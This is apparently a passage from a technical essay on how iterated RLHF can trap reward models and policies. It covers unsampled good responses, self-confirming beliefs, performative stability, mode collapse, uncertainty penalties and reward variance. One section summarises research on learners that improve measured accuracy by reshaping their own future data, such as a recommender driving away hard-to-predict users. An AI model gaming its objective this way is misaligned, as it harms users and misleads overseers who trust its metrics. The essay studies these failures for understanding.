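| 0.5 | 1.1% | 46 pairs | 0.94 | 2.94 | 1.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.0033% | 3 rounds of 5,000 pairs | 0.95 | 3.00 | 1.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.00000018% | 55,000 rounds of 5,000 pairs | 0.98 | 3.00 | 1.99 |

With $\beta=0.5$, the first round contains about 108 copies of B and corrects the error. With $\beta=0.2$, the chance that B has never appeared falls to 4% after ten rounds. With $\beta=0.1$ and one round a week, the developers would wait about a thousand years for B to appear. The shortfall is nearly the same in all three cases. The wait is so sensitive to $\beta$ because the policy gives B only $e^{-2/\beta}$ times as often as A1, so halving $\beta$ squares this ratio.

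Even when B appears, the first label may be misleading. Judges prefer B to A1 88% of the time and to A2 90% of the time, so B has about an 11% chance of losing its first comparison. If the reward model can score each response independently and this is the only comparison involving B, minimising the loss pushes B's score down without limit after a defeat and up without limit after a win. In practice, developers stop training early or penalise extreme scores, but a defeat would still make B rarer, so they would have to wait even longer for a second comparison.

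### What guarantees for repeated retraining require

Several theorems show that simple retraining is enough to find a good policy. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop in which each round collects one comparison between a response from the current policy and one from the reference policy. The developers then refit the reward model to all comparisons so far and train the next policy on it. The method is "greedy" because the policy uses the reward model's scores as they are, with no bonus for responses with little data. The paper proves that the policy's total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only in proportion to $\log T$, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero.

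The proof relies on the KL penalty. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the trained policy gives every response at least $e^{-1/\beta}$ times as often as the reference policy does. A response that is common under the reference policy can still become rare, but this bound limits how rare. The second response in each pair adds protection because it always comes from the reference policy. In the three-response example, the reference policy is uniform, so about 1,700 of 5,000 pairs would have B as their second response, and the first round would correct B's score.

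This protection is weak if the reference policy rarely gives the good response. If it gave B once in a million responses, B would appear as the second response in only about one in every 200 rounds of 5,000 pairs. The guarantee also includes a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 148 for $\beta=0.2$ and about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, which used six possible responses and $\beta=1$, greedy training did almost as well as methods with a bonus for uncertain responses. But with $\beta=1$ and scores between 0 and 1, no response can become more than 2.7 times rarer than under the reference policy, so the trained policy was unlikely to stop sampling a good response.

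Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves a related result for the more common loop, in which both responses come from the current policy. Kang measures the true reward lost by always choosing the response that the reward model scores highest. Summed over all rounds, this loss stays below a fixed limit however long training continues, so the reward model eventually ranks the right response first. The result requires that the class of reward models contains the true reward, and that every reward model in the class scores its top response above the rest by some minimum margin.

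The limit can be enormous. For pairwise comparisons it contains the factor $e^{8R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the largest absolute score that any reward model in the class gives once each prompt's scores average zero under the reference policy. In the three-response example $R$ is at least 1.4, so with $\beta=0.2$ the factor is more than $10^{24}$. The actual wait is far shorter, but the developers have no reason from the theorem alone to expect B to be sampled soon. Kang's simulations, like Wu and colleagues', used six responses, a uniform reference policy and a fairly strong penalty ($\beta$ between 1/3 and 1). The loss fell to nearly zero well before the hundredth comparison.

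Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, construct a case in which retraining on the policy's own samples must take exponentially long, so a long wait is not just an artefact of loose bounds. They study online direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. Kang notes that, if the optimisation is exact, this method gives the same policies as fitting a reward model and then solving the KL-penalised problem.

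Their example has two responses, with true rewards of 1 and 0.5. The reference policy gives the better one with probability $e^{-1/(8\beta)}$, and training can choose only between the reference policy and the best policy. Each round draws two responses from the current policy, starting with the reference policy, and nearly always both are copies of the worse response. Comparing two copies gives a loss of 0.693 under either policy, so if training keeps the reference policy when losses tie, the next round repeats the same situation. The better response has a roughly 37% chance of not appearing in the first $\tfrac12e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds, which is about 260 rounds for $\beta=0.02$ and 134,000 for $\beta=0.01$. In that case, the shortfall is at least 1/8 throughout those rounds.

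This lower bound is compatible with Wu and colleagues' upper bound. A shortfall of 1/8 in each of those rounds adds up to $e^{1/(8\beta)}/16$, which is well within a bound that contains the factor $e^{1/\beta}$. Logarithmic growth in $T$ describes the long run and is consistent with a very long initial period in which nothing improves.

In Xie and colleagues' case the good response is rare because the reference policy seldom produces it, and in the three-response example because its score is low. The effects of these two causes multiply, so if the reference policy in the three-response example produced B once in 1,000 responses instead of once in three, and split the rest equally between A1 and A2, the average wait with $\beta=0.2$ would rise from 3 rounds to about 1,500.

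Xie and colleagues point out that a novel, correct proof is much easier to recognise than to write. Judges might pick such a proof at once, but a policy sampling from its usual outputs is unlikely to write one by chance. Because the problem lies in sampling rather than judgement, some methods steer training towards responses that the comparisons so far cover poorly, as *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) does.

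Drawing one response of each pair from the reference policy also has a drawback. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that comparisons are uninformative when one response is much weaker than the other. Suppose two good responses are 6 and 7 points better than a typical response from the reference policy. Judges would prefer them to the typical response 99.75% and 99.91% of the time, so developers would need thousands of labels to find out which of the two is better. If judges compared the two directly, the better one would win 73% of the time. The reference policy may still produce responses that the current policy has dropped, but comparisons among the current policy's own outputs give developers more information about how to improve on them.

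### Generalisation can rescue a response or bury it

So far each response has had its own score, which only comparisons involving that response could change. Real reward models are neural networks that compute all scores from shared parameters, so labels on A1 and A2 also affect the score of B. This may correct the error without anyone seeing B.

Suppose the responses are proofs, and the reward model's score is a weighted sum of the number of steps a proof justifies and the number of its steps that are unusual.

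| Response | Justified steps | Unusual steps | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| A2 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| B | 15 | 10 | 3.0 |

The true reward is 0.2 per justified step, and unusual steps don't affect it. A reward model with these weights would score B at 3.0, even with no labels on B. But a reward model that starts from 1.0 and subtracts 0.2 for each unusual step also scores A1 and A2 correctly, and it scores B at −1.0. Comparisons between A1 and A2 cannot distinguish the two models. They show only that one more justified step and one fewer unusual step together add 0.2 points, not how much each contributes.

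Adding a fourth response, C, can correct B's score. Suppose C has 6 justified steps and 2 unusual ones, which gives it a true reward of 1.2. The mistaken reward model scores it at 0.6, which makes C less common but doesn't eliminate it. If the reference policy produces all four responses equally often and $\beta=0.2$, the policy produces C 9% of the time, and about 820 of 5,000 pairs compare it with A1 or A2. The labels on these pairs determine both weights well enough to estimate B's score to within about half a point. The reward model therefore gives B a high score before B has ever been sampled, and the next policy produces B nearly every time.

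*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the general rule for scores of this form. If $d$ features determine the score, a small set of responses is enough to learn the best policy, provided their features vary in all $d$ directions. In the proof example, A1 and A2 differ in only one direction, and C supplies the second.

When the data don't determine some direction in the weights, the result depends on details of training that have nothing to do with quality. Suppose the developers refit the weights from scratch on comparisons between A1 and A2, with a slight penalty on large weights. The smallest weights that fit are 0.1 for a justified step and −0.1 for an unusual one. These weights give B the same score as A1, so the policy gives B 42% of the time, and the next round of labels corrects the score. If the developers instead continue training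 from the mistaken weights, the weights don't change, because they already fit the data.

If the reward model had started with the correct weights, the same refit from scratch on A1 and A2 alone would have lowered B's score from 3.0 to 1.0. The policy would still have produced B often enough for judges to expose the mistake, but if the score had fallen much further, they might not have seen B again.

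Generalisation is therefore most likely to help when the missing response combines qualities that vary among the responses the policy produces. It is least reliable when the missing response is good in a way that none of the others are. An example could be a correct but unfamiliar method of proof, if the policy currently uses only the standard method.

### Beliefs that experience never contradicts

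Economists have studied the same kind of trap since at least the 1970s. A person who wrongly believes that a restaurant is bad doesn't eat there, and so never learns otherwise. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, formalized this idea for games that people play repeatedly. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to what that player believes about the others. These beliefs must be correct about everything that happens when all players follow their strategies, but they can be wrong about what would happen if somebody did something else. Since players never observe anything that contradicts their beliefs, they have no reason to change.

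A Nash equilibrium is more demanding because it requires each player's strategy to be a best response to what the others actually do, and a player with a false belief might gain by switching strategies. Levine and Fudenberg show how the two kinds of equilibrium can differ and when they coincide.

The retraining loop has the same structure. The reward model corresponds to the belief, the policy to the strategy, and the judges to the other players, because the developers don't know how the judges would respond to B. The policy is optimal under the reward model, and the reward model is accurate on the outputs the policy produces. The match is exact only if the policy gives B zero probability. A KL-penalised policy gives every response some probability, but the difference hardly matters if developers have to wait 55,000 rounds to see B.

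Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, call such false beliefs "superstitions" and apply the idea to economic policy makers. The Lucas critique is the warning that a relationship estimated under one economic policy may not hold under another. A government, like a developer, chooses its policy using a model fitted to the results of earlier policies, and the model may be wrong about policies no one has tried.

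Later work on these equilibria also contains a counterpart to generalisation. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) note that a self-confirming equilibrium requires only that players' beliefs fit the outcomes they observe, regardless of what they know beforehand. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine therefore developed a stricter version in which players use information about their opponents' payoffs to predict how those opponents would react to an untried move. This rules out some false beliefs that observation alone would not, much as the features of A1, A2 and C ruled out the wrong score for B. It works only to the extent that the prior information is correct.

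Research on "bandit" problems addresses why a learner would not simply try everything once. The name comes from slot machines. A player faces several arms with unknown average payouts and learns about an arm only by pulling it. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied this to a shop that sets prices without knowing the demand at each price. He found that a seller who follows the best long-run strategy is not, in general, certain to eventually learn how demand depends on price.

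For example, suppose a seller's usual price earns an average of 0.5 per customer. At a new price, each customer either buys, which earns 1, or does not. The chance of a sale is either 0.7 or 0.3, and the seller considers both equally likely. Each customer's profit counts for 10% less than the previous one's. The best strategy is to try the new price and give it up once failed sales outnumber successful ones by two. Even if the new price is better, the seller gives it up with probability $(3/7)^2$, or about 18%. The seller then never uses it again, gets no further evidence about it, and loses an average of 0.2 per customer.

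A greedy seller, who cares only about the profit from the next customer, does worse. If this seller tries the new price at the start, when both prices look equally good, they will abandon it as soon as failures outnumber successes by one. This happens with 43% probability even if the new price is better.

Greedy RLHF resembles the second seller, because developers train each policy for high scores now and attach no value to what they might learn from its outputs. But the KL penalty keeps the probability of every response that the reference policy can give above zero, so a bad run of labels delays the discovery of a good response without ruling it out. The guarantees of Wu and colleagues and of Kang depend on this. With a small $\beta$, the delay may be so long that the response is never sampled in practice.

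### Accurate predictions that harm patients

A medical model's predictions can stay accurate after doctors start to use it, even as its use leads to worse results for patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) studies models that predict a patient's outcome to help doctors decide whom to treat. Its main illustration is hypothetical but rests on realistic medical assumptions.

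A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer, but because of the side effects it wants to limit the treatment to those with the best prospects. Researchers use past records to build a model that predicts from a tumour's growth rate whether the patient will live another six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped most.

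To see what happens to accuracy, suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with treatment and 20% without it.

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
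| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival overall | 50% | 40% |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Discrimination is a model's ability to tell apart patients with different outcomes. The usual measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a better prediction than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises here because the hospital's decision has widened the gap between the two groups. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

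van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever three things are true: the hospital used to treat everyone, it now treats only those with a good predicted outcome, and the treatment helps the patients who lose it. Their proof covers a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth. In simulations across a range of plausible treatment effects, they found that the AUC could rise by more than 0.1 while patients came to harm, and that this did not require the treatment to work very differently in the two groups.

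A rising AUC can be a good sign. If the hospital had previously treated nobody and now gave an effective treatment to the patients with the best prospects, the gap between them and the other patients would widen because the treated patients were doing better. The AUC can also fall because a model is helping patients. If doctors give an effective drug to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, their risk falls towards everyone else's, and the groups become harder to tell apart. The declining accuracy of the reward models in the iterated RLHF experiments of 2022 may have been a similar case.

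The second theorem is about calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 40% of the patients it gives a 40% chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both on the historical data and after the hospital starts to use it, then using it did not change outcomes. For each group of patients, either the hospital did not change the treatment or the treatment has no effect. Any change of treatment that affects survival makes the old predictions wrong for those patients, so a model must lose its calibration if using it helps or harms them.

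In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and after the change only 20% survive. A calibration check would reveal this. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new data, the check no longer detects a problem. The new model correctly predicts 20%, the hospital still withholds treatment from these patients, and the next batch of data confirms the prediction. The model is now performatively stable, calibrated on its own induced distribution, and harmful. The theorem does not exclude this, because it compares outcomes with those under the original treatment policy, whereas the retrained model was trained only on data from the new one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider only a single deployment without retraining.

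This case closely parallels reward models in one respect, because in both, a decision based on the model determines which evidence people collect afterwards. The hospital no longer observes how patients with fast-growing tumours do with radiotherapy, and the developers do not observe how judges compare B with A1. Good predictions on the remaining data don't show whether either model is right about these missing cases.

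But the medical prediction is self-fulfilling, and the low score for B is not. Withholding radiotherapy lowers survival, so the retrained model's prediction of 20% is true. B's true reward is still 3.0 after the reward model scores it at −1.0. That score is false, and B would probably win even a single comparison, but nobody runs one. The hospital's mistake is to use a true prediction for the wrong purpose. To decide whom to treat, it needs to know how much longer patients live because of the treatment, and it cannot learn that from even an accurate forecast of survival under current practice.

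The hospital also has an advantage over the developers because it once treated everyone. Its old records show that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours used to survive, and comparing that with the present rate would at least raise suspicion. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that such before-and-after comparisons can mislead if other things changed in the meantime, and recommend trials that give the model to some randomly chosen caregivers but not others. The developers may have no old records of B, if neither the reference policy nor any later one has produced it.

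## Policies that narrow to outputs that are easy to judge

A reward model can be accurate on its policy's outputs because judges' picks between those outputs are easy to predict. This does no harm if the outputs are also the best ones, but some training methods favour predictable outputs over better ones. Others produce outputs so alike that judges cannot tell them apart, which gives the next round of training little to learn from.

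### Two meanings of "easy"

Judges may agree strongly. If one response in each pair contains an obvious mistake, 95% of judges might pick the other. A reward model that predicts this 95% has an expected loss of 0.199, far below the 0.693 of a model that scores both responses equally. (Agreement doesn't show that the judges are right, since they may share an error.)

The two responses may instead be near-duplicates. Judges can then only guess, so each response wins half the time. A reward model that gives both responses the same score is perfectly calibrated, and its loss is 0.693, the lowest any reward model can achieve on such pairs.

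Refitting cannot change the entropy of the judges' picks, so stability depends only on the excess loss, which is the part of the loss above that entropy. Performative risk includes both the excess loss and the entropy.

| Type of comparison | Entropy of the picks | Excess loss of a perfect predictor | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges agree 95% of the time | 0.199 | 0 | 95% |
| Judges agree 70% of the time | 0.611 | 0 | 70% |
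| Near-duplicates | 0.693 | 0 | 50% |

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the judge's pick the higher score. On near-duplicates it is about 50% for every reward model. Suppose 80% of a policy's pairs are near-duplicates and judges agree 95% of the time on the rest. A perfect reward model is then 59% accurate, and one that ranks every distinguishable pair backwards is still 41% accurate.

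Minimising performative risk therefore favours outputs on which judges agree and discourages near-duplicates. Ordinary RLHF, by contrast, maximises the score however much judges disagree, and often produces near-duplicates.

### Where reward maximisation leads

Suppose a policy can answer a research question with either a standard summary, which has a true reward of 1, or an original analysis, which has a true reward of 2. Summaries are easy to judge because their usual flaw is a factual error, so judges comparing two of them agree 95% of the time. Analyses are harder to judge, and agreement between judges drops to 70%. The reference policy produces both equally often, and the reward model scores both correctly.

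With $\beta=0.1$, the trained policy produces analyses $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as often as summaries. Here, maximising reward favours the better kind of output, even though judges disagree more about it.

The same exponential also removes variety within a region. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, work out what happens when a fraction $p$ of judges prefers one of two responses. The trained policy gives that response a probability proportional to

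$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$$

They report that developers typically set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the judges' preferences to a power between 10 and 100. If the reference policy gives both responses equally often and 80% of judges prefer the first, a policy with $\beta=0.1$ gives the first 99.9999% of the time. About two in a million pairs sampled from that policy would contain both responses.

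Even a slight preference has a large effect on the policy. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem for which 60% of preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy would try classical constructions 98% of the time, and would nearly always fail if the problem needed coordinates.

A policy can also be narrow because its reference policy was. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual training objective often has a narrow optimum, so even a perfect optimiser would lose diversity. When two responses have the same reward, training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If the reference policy gives one of them 99 times as often as the other, so does the trained policy. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that a smaller $\beta$ doesn't change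 this ratio.

The KL penalty does little to preserve variety. It averages over the trained policy's own outputs, so, as *ARMOR* (2026) explains, it penalises responses that the reference policy rarely gives but not the loss of responses that the reference policy does give. Losing those responses raises the penalty indirectly, but only slightly. If the trained policy drops responses that hold 99% of the reference policy's probability and keeps the rest in their original proportions, the divergence is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. With $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is about 0.46 points of reward.

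*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse because the optimal policy gives positive probability to every output the reference policy can produce. But that probability may be too small for an output to appear in practice, as with response B earlier. The paper also notes that the optimal policy concentrates on the highest-valued outputs as the penalty weakens.

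Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to reward maximisation, which the penalty counteracts. Both accounts fit the same formula. Without the penalty, the policy would give only its highest-scoring response, so the penalty does add variety. But a single coefficient $\beta$ controls both how varied the policy is and how closely it follows the reference policy, so lowering $\beta$ to let the policy move further from the reference also reduces variety. Slocum and colleagues propose separate coefficients for the two.

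A policy of limited capacity may narrow even when the exact optimum is broad. If all valid outputs earn the same reward and invalid ones earn nothing, the exact optimum for a very small $\beta$ is the reference policy restricted to valid outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this kind of reward on "bigram" policies, which choose each symbol based only on the previous one. With $\beta=0.02$ and eight random starting models, an average of 99.6% of outputs were valid, but the policies had almost no variety left. Their divergence from the target distribution averaged 5.86, against 0.95 for the closest policy of the same type. Only 43% of that closest policy's outputs were valid, so the trained policies had gained validity by losing variety.

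### Penalties for uncertain rewards

To guard against responses that the reward model overrates, developers often lower the score wherever it seems uncertain. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) calls this approach pessimism. Typically, developers train several reward models and use either the lowest score or the average score minus a multiple of the variance.

The case for pessimism is that a high score may be due to estimation error. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) illustrates this with three options, of which the first has the highest estimated reward but the least reliable estimate. A policy that ignores reliability favors the first option, while a cautious one prefers the others. In the shortfall inequality, pessimism reduces the overvaluation term $\mathbb{E}_p[r-U]$ but can increase the undervaluation term $\mathbb{E}_q[U-r]$, because the best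 responses may also have uncertain scores.

In the research example, let the reward model's uncertainty be 0.1 for summaries and 0.8 for analyses. With a penalty of $k$ times the uncertainty, summaries score $1-0.1k$ and analyses score $2-0.8k$. Summaries score higher when $0.7k>1$, or $k>1.43$.

| $k$ | Score of summaries | Score of analyses | Policy gives an analysis ($\beta=0.1$) | Average true reward |
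|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 99.995% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 95% | 1.95 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.8% | 1.02 |
| 3 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.0017% | 1.00 |

Taking the lowest score can have the same effect without any $k$. If three reward models score analyses at 2.9, 2.3 and 0.8, and summaries at 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9, the averages of 2.0 and 1.0 are exactly right, but the lowest scores favour summaries by 0.9 to 0.8. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that this method prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one of the reward models does not overrate the response, but that it can reduce performance because it is conservative.

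Whether the mistake lasts depends on where the uncertainty comes from. If the reward model is unsure about analyses because it has seen few of them, new labels will help, provided that the policy still produces analyses to label. With $k=2$, about 180 of 10,000 responses are analyses. If labels on these halve the uncertainty to 0.4, the penalised score of analyses rises to 1.2, and the next policy returns to them. With $k=3$, only one response in 60,000 is an analysis, so the penalty prevents the developers from collecting the labels that would reduce it. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) presents such a restriction as an advantage because it keeps the policy where the reward model is reliable, but this is an advantage only if the responses there are good enough.

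Collecting more labels cannot remove a penalty that depends on disagreement among judges. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests assigning higher uncertainty to comparisons with inconsistent labels and making the policy averse to that uncertainty, although it also distinguishes genuine disagreement from unreliable labelling. The distinction matters because judges can disagree strongly about a pair even when the score gap is known precisely. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, 1,000 labels on a pair that judges split 70 to 30 give an estimate of the gap with a standard error of 0.07. If they split 95 to 5, the standard error is 0.15. A penalty that treats disagreement as uncertainty about the gap can therefore be largest for the pairs whose gaps are known most precisely.

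### Discarding disputed labels

Developers often clean their data by dropping comparisons on which judges disagree, which removes many mistaken labels. Slocum and colleagues mention that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that researchers attribute much of this to random noise. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models together to select which labels to keep and which to reverse. People agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones. With a single older reward model, those figures were only 69% and 57%, respectively.

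But filtering also removes real information, especially about pairs that are hard to judge. Suppose three judges label every pair independently, and the developers keep only unanimous pairs. If each judge has a 95% chance of picking the better output, all three agree on 86% of pairs. If that chance falls to 70%, they agree on only 37%.

The surviving labels also exaggerate how much better the winner is. When 70% of judges prefer a response, it wins 93% of the unanimous verdicts. In general, if the true score gap is $d$, the probability that the better response wins, given a unanimous verdict, is

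$$\frac{\sigma(d)^3}{\sigma(d)^3+\sigma(-d)^3}=\sigma(3d)$$

A reward model fitted to these labels learns a gap three times the true one for every pair. Unless the developers rescale the scores, this affects the policy just as dividing $\beta$ by three would. With $\beta=0.3$, for example, the policy's odds between two responses that judges split 70 to 30 would rise from 17 to 1 to nearly 5,000 to 1. Filtering can therefore narrow a policy even when every surviving label is correct.

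It is less clear whether the filter also moves the policy from analyses to summaries. The filter leaves fewer labels on analyses, so their scores depend more on generalisation from other responses and can be too high or too low.

Filters in use may discard less of the hard material than this calculation suggests. *PADMÉ* (2026), which builds test data for AI judges, asked three people to label 150 pairs and say how certain they were. Their agreement was 0.55 on the 41 pairs that all three were certain about and 0.27 on the others, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI filters removed pairs that people disagreed on, but didn't keep significantly more of the pairs that people felt certain about. Average confidence after filtering was only 1.51 out of 2.

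Disputed pairs are also too common to ignore. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that the two responses' ratings differed by less than one point in about half of all pairs in two public datasets. Its method keeps these pairs but trains the policy to imitate the preferred response instead of widening the gap between the two. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes another option in its review of earlier work, which is to record ties in the judges' data so that training doesn't have to pick a winner between two similar responses.

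### Minimising performative risk directly

Suppose the developers in the research example look for the reward model with the lowest performative risk. The best reward model has a loss of 0.611 if the policy produces only analyses and 0.199 if it produces only summaries. The developers therefore end up with a policy that produces summaries, which have half the true reward of analyses.

The reward model can make the policy write summaries only by scoring analyses too low. This error adds almost nothing to its measured loss, because the policy then produces hardly any analyses for judges to compare. Suppose judges prefer an analysis to a summary 73% of the time, as a one-point gap predicts. With $\beta=0.1$, the performative risk first rises from 0.611 to about 0.614 as the policy starts to mix in summaries, because the reward model has to understate the gap. The risk falls once summaries exceed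 about 12% of the outputs, and it approaches 0.199 as they replace analyses entirely.

The correct reward model, whose policy writes analyses, is stable: refitting doesn't change it because it already predicts the 70% agreement exactly. Performative optimality can therefore be a worse target than stability. Minimising performative risk here makes the policy abandon the better kind of response altogether, whereas in the earlier example with responses A and B it only made the policy mix the two more evenly.

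Ordinary retraining doesn't minimise performative risk, so a developer would have to minimise it deliberately. One option is the two-stage method of Miller and colleagues, which first estimates how each model would change the data and then chooses the model with the lowest predicted risk. This makes sense if the goal is accurate forecasts, but in RLHF they are only a means to a better policy.

### Incentives to make outcomes predictable

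Developers may also reward predictability without meaning to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learning systems that can improve their measured performance by changing their own future data. For instance, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its users like or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

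Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner that would learn the behaviour with unlimited capacity and training, and hidden from one that would not. A learner pursues the incentive if it performs the behaviour. It may not pursue a revealed incentive, for example because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

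In the simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The best honest prediction is zero for both, which gives an average total squared error of 2 when each number has a variance of 1. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other becomes zero at the next step. Predicting just above 0.5 every time adds about 0.25 to the error on the first number but removes the error on the second, for a total of about 1.25.

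Ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this, because it adjusts each prediction to the current data and ignores the effect on later data. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with slightly altered copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often made the dishonest prediction. The loss function had not changed, but selection favoured learners whose earlier predictions had made their later data easier to predict.

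They found a similar effect in a simulated news service, where showing users an article increases their interest in its topic, and users who dislike the top article become less likely to return. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy exceeded 60%. Some change is guaranteed by the simulation's design, so the result shows that selection can increase that change but doesn't show that real news services behave this way.

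In RLHF, fitting a reward model to a fixed batch of labels likewise hides the incentive to shift the policy toward outputs that are easy to judge. But a developer would select for low performative risk by running several complete retraining loops with different settings and keeping the one whose reward model best predicts judges' picks on its own policy's outputs. In the research example, a loop that had drifted to summaries would win with 95% accuracy over a loop that produced analyses, where accuracy could not exceed 70%. Krueger and colleagues did not test RLHF, so how often this happens is an open question.

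### Why training slows when outputs score alike

When a policy is narrow, judges in the next round compare similar responses, so their labels contain little information about other kinds of response. The reward model also gives these responses similar scores, which weakens the signal that reinforcement learning uses to improve the policy.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this signal. They define the reward variance as the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses sampled independently:

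$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, so a reward model may rank every response correctly and still score them so close together that the reward variance is near zero.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's average and lower the probability of the rest. If all likely responses score about the same, there is almost nothing to raise or lower. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to increase the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

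$$\big(\text{average reward variance of the starting policy}\big)^{-1/3}$$

with the other properties of the policy held fixed. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 thus raises this minimum time tenfold. The result holds for the true reward as well as for the reward model's score, with or without a KL penalty. The main step in the proof is to show that the gradient, which is small at the start, cannot grow quickly, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too.

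In the earlier example, responses A1, A2 and B score 1.0, 0.8 and −1.0. The reference policy gives all three equally often, so the reward variance is 0.81. The trained policy has narrowed to almost only A1 and A2, which reduces the variance to 0.008.

Suppose the developers then learn that B is the best response and correct its score to 3.0. If they continue training from the narrow policy, the variance is still only 0.008, because the policy produces B about 3 times in 100,000. For a simple policy with one adjustable parameter per response, B's probability at first grows at a rate proportional to its square, so B would take thousands of times longer to become common than if training had started from the reference policy. Developers who restart each round from the reference policy avoid this delay.

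### Perfectly accurate reward models that teach badly

Razin and colleagues use reward variance to show that a more accurate reward model can be worse for training a policy. For any starting policy, they construct two reward models. One ranks every pair of responses correctly but gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce, so training can take arbitrarily long to reach a given improvement in true reward. The other ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives one good response a much higher score than any other, so the time to reach that improvement has an upper limit inversely proportional to the starting policy's probability of producing that response.

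The second reward model's accuracy can be as low as $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of possible responses. With 1,000 responses, that would be 0.2%. The proof assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate parameter for each response, so it shows that this can happen but not that it is typical. It also doesn't show that accuracy is harmful, since at almost any level of accuracy, the policy learns quickly from some reward models and slowly from others.

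A related theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the starting policy. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's likely responses but nearly equal scores to another's. Such problems don't arise if developers sample several responses and show the user the highest-scoring one, because a perfectly accurate reward model is always best for that purpose.

In their experiments, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They used a stronger reward model, called the gold reward model, in place of the true reward, both to supply the labels and to measure the results. They trained five reward models on comparisons from an existing dataset mixed in different proportions with comparisons between the starting policy's own outputs. They also altered the gold reward model so that it still ranked responses perfectly but gave them scores that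 were closer together. They put all the scores on a common scale to make the variances comparable.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the starting policy's outputs | Accuracy on the dataset's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
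| Gold ranking with less separation | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

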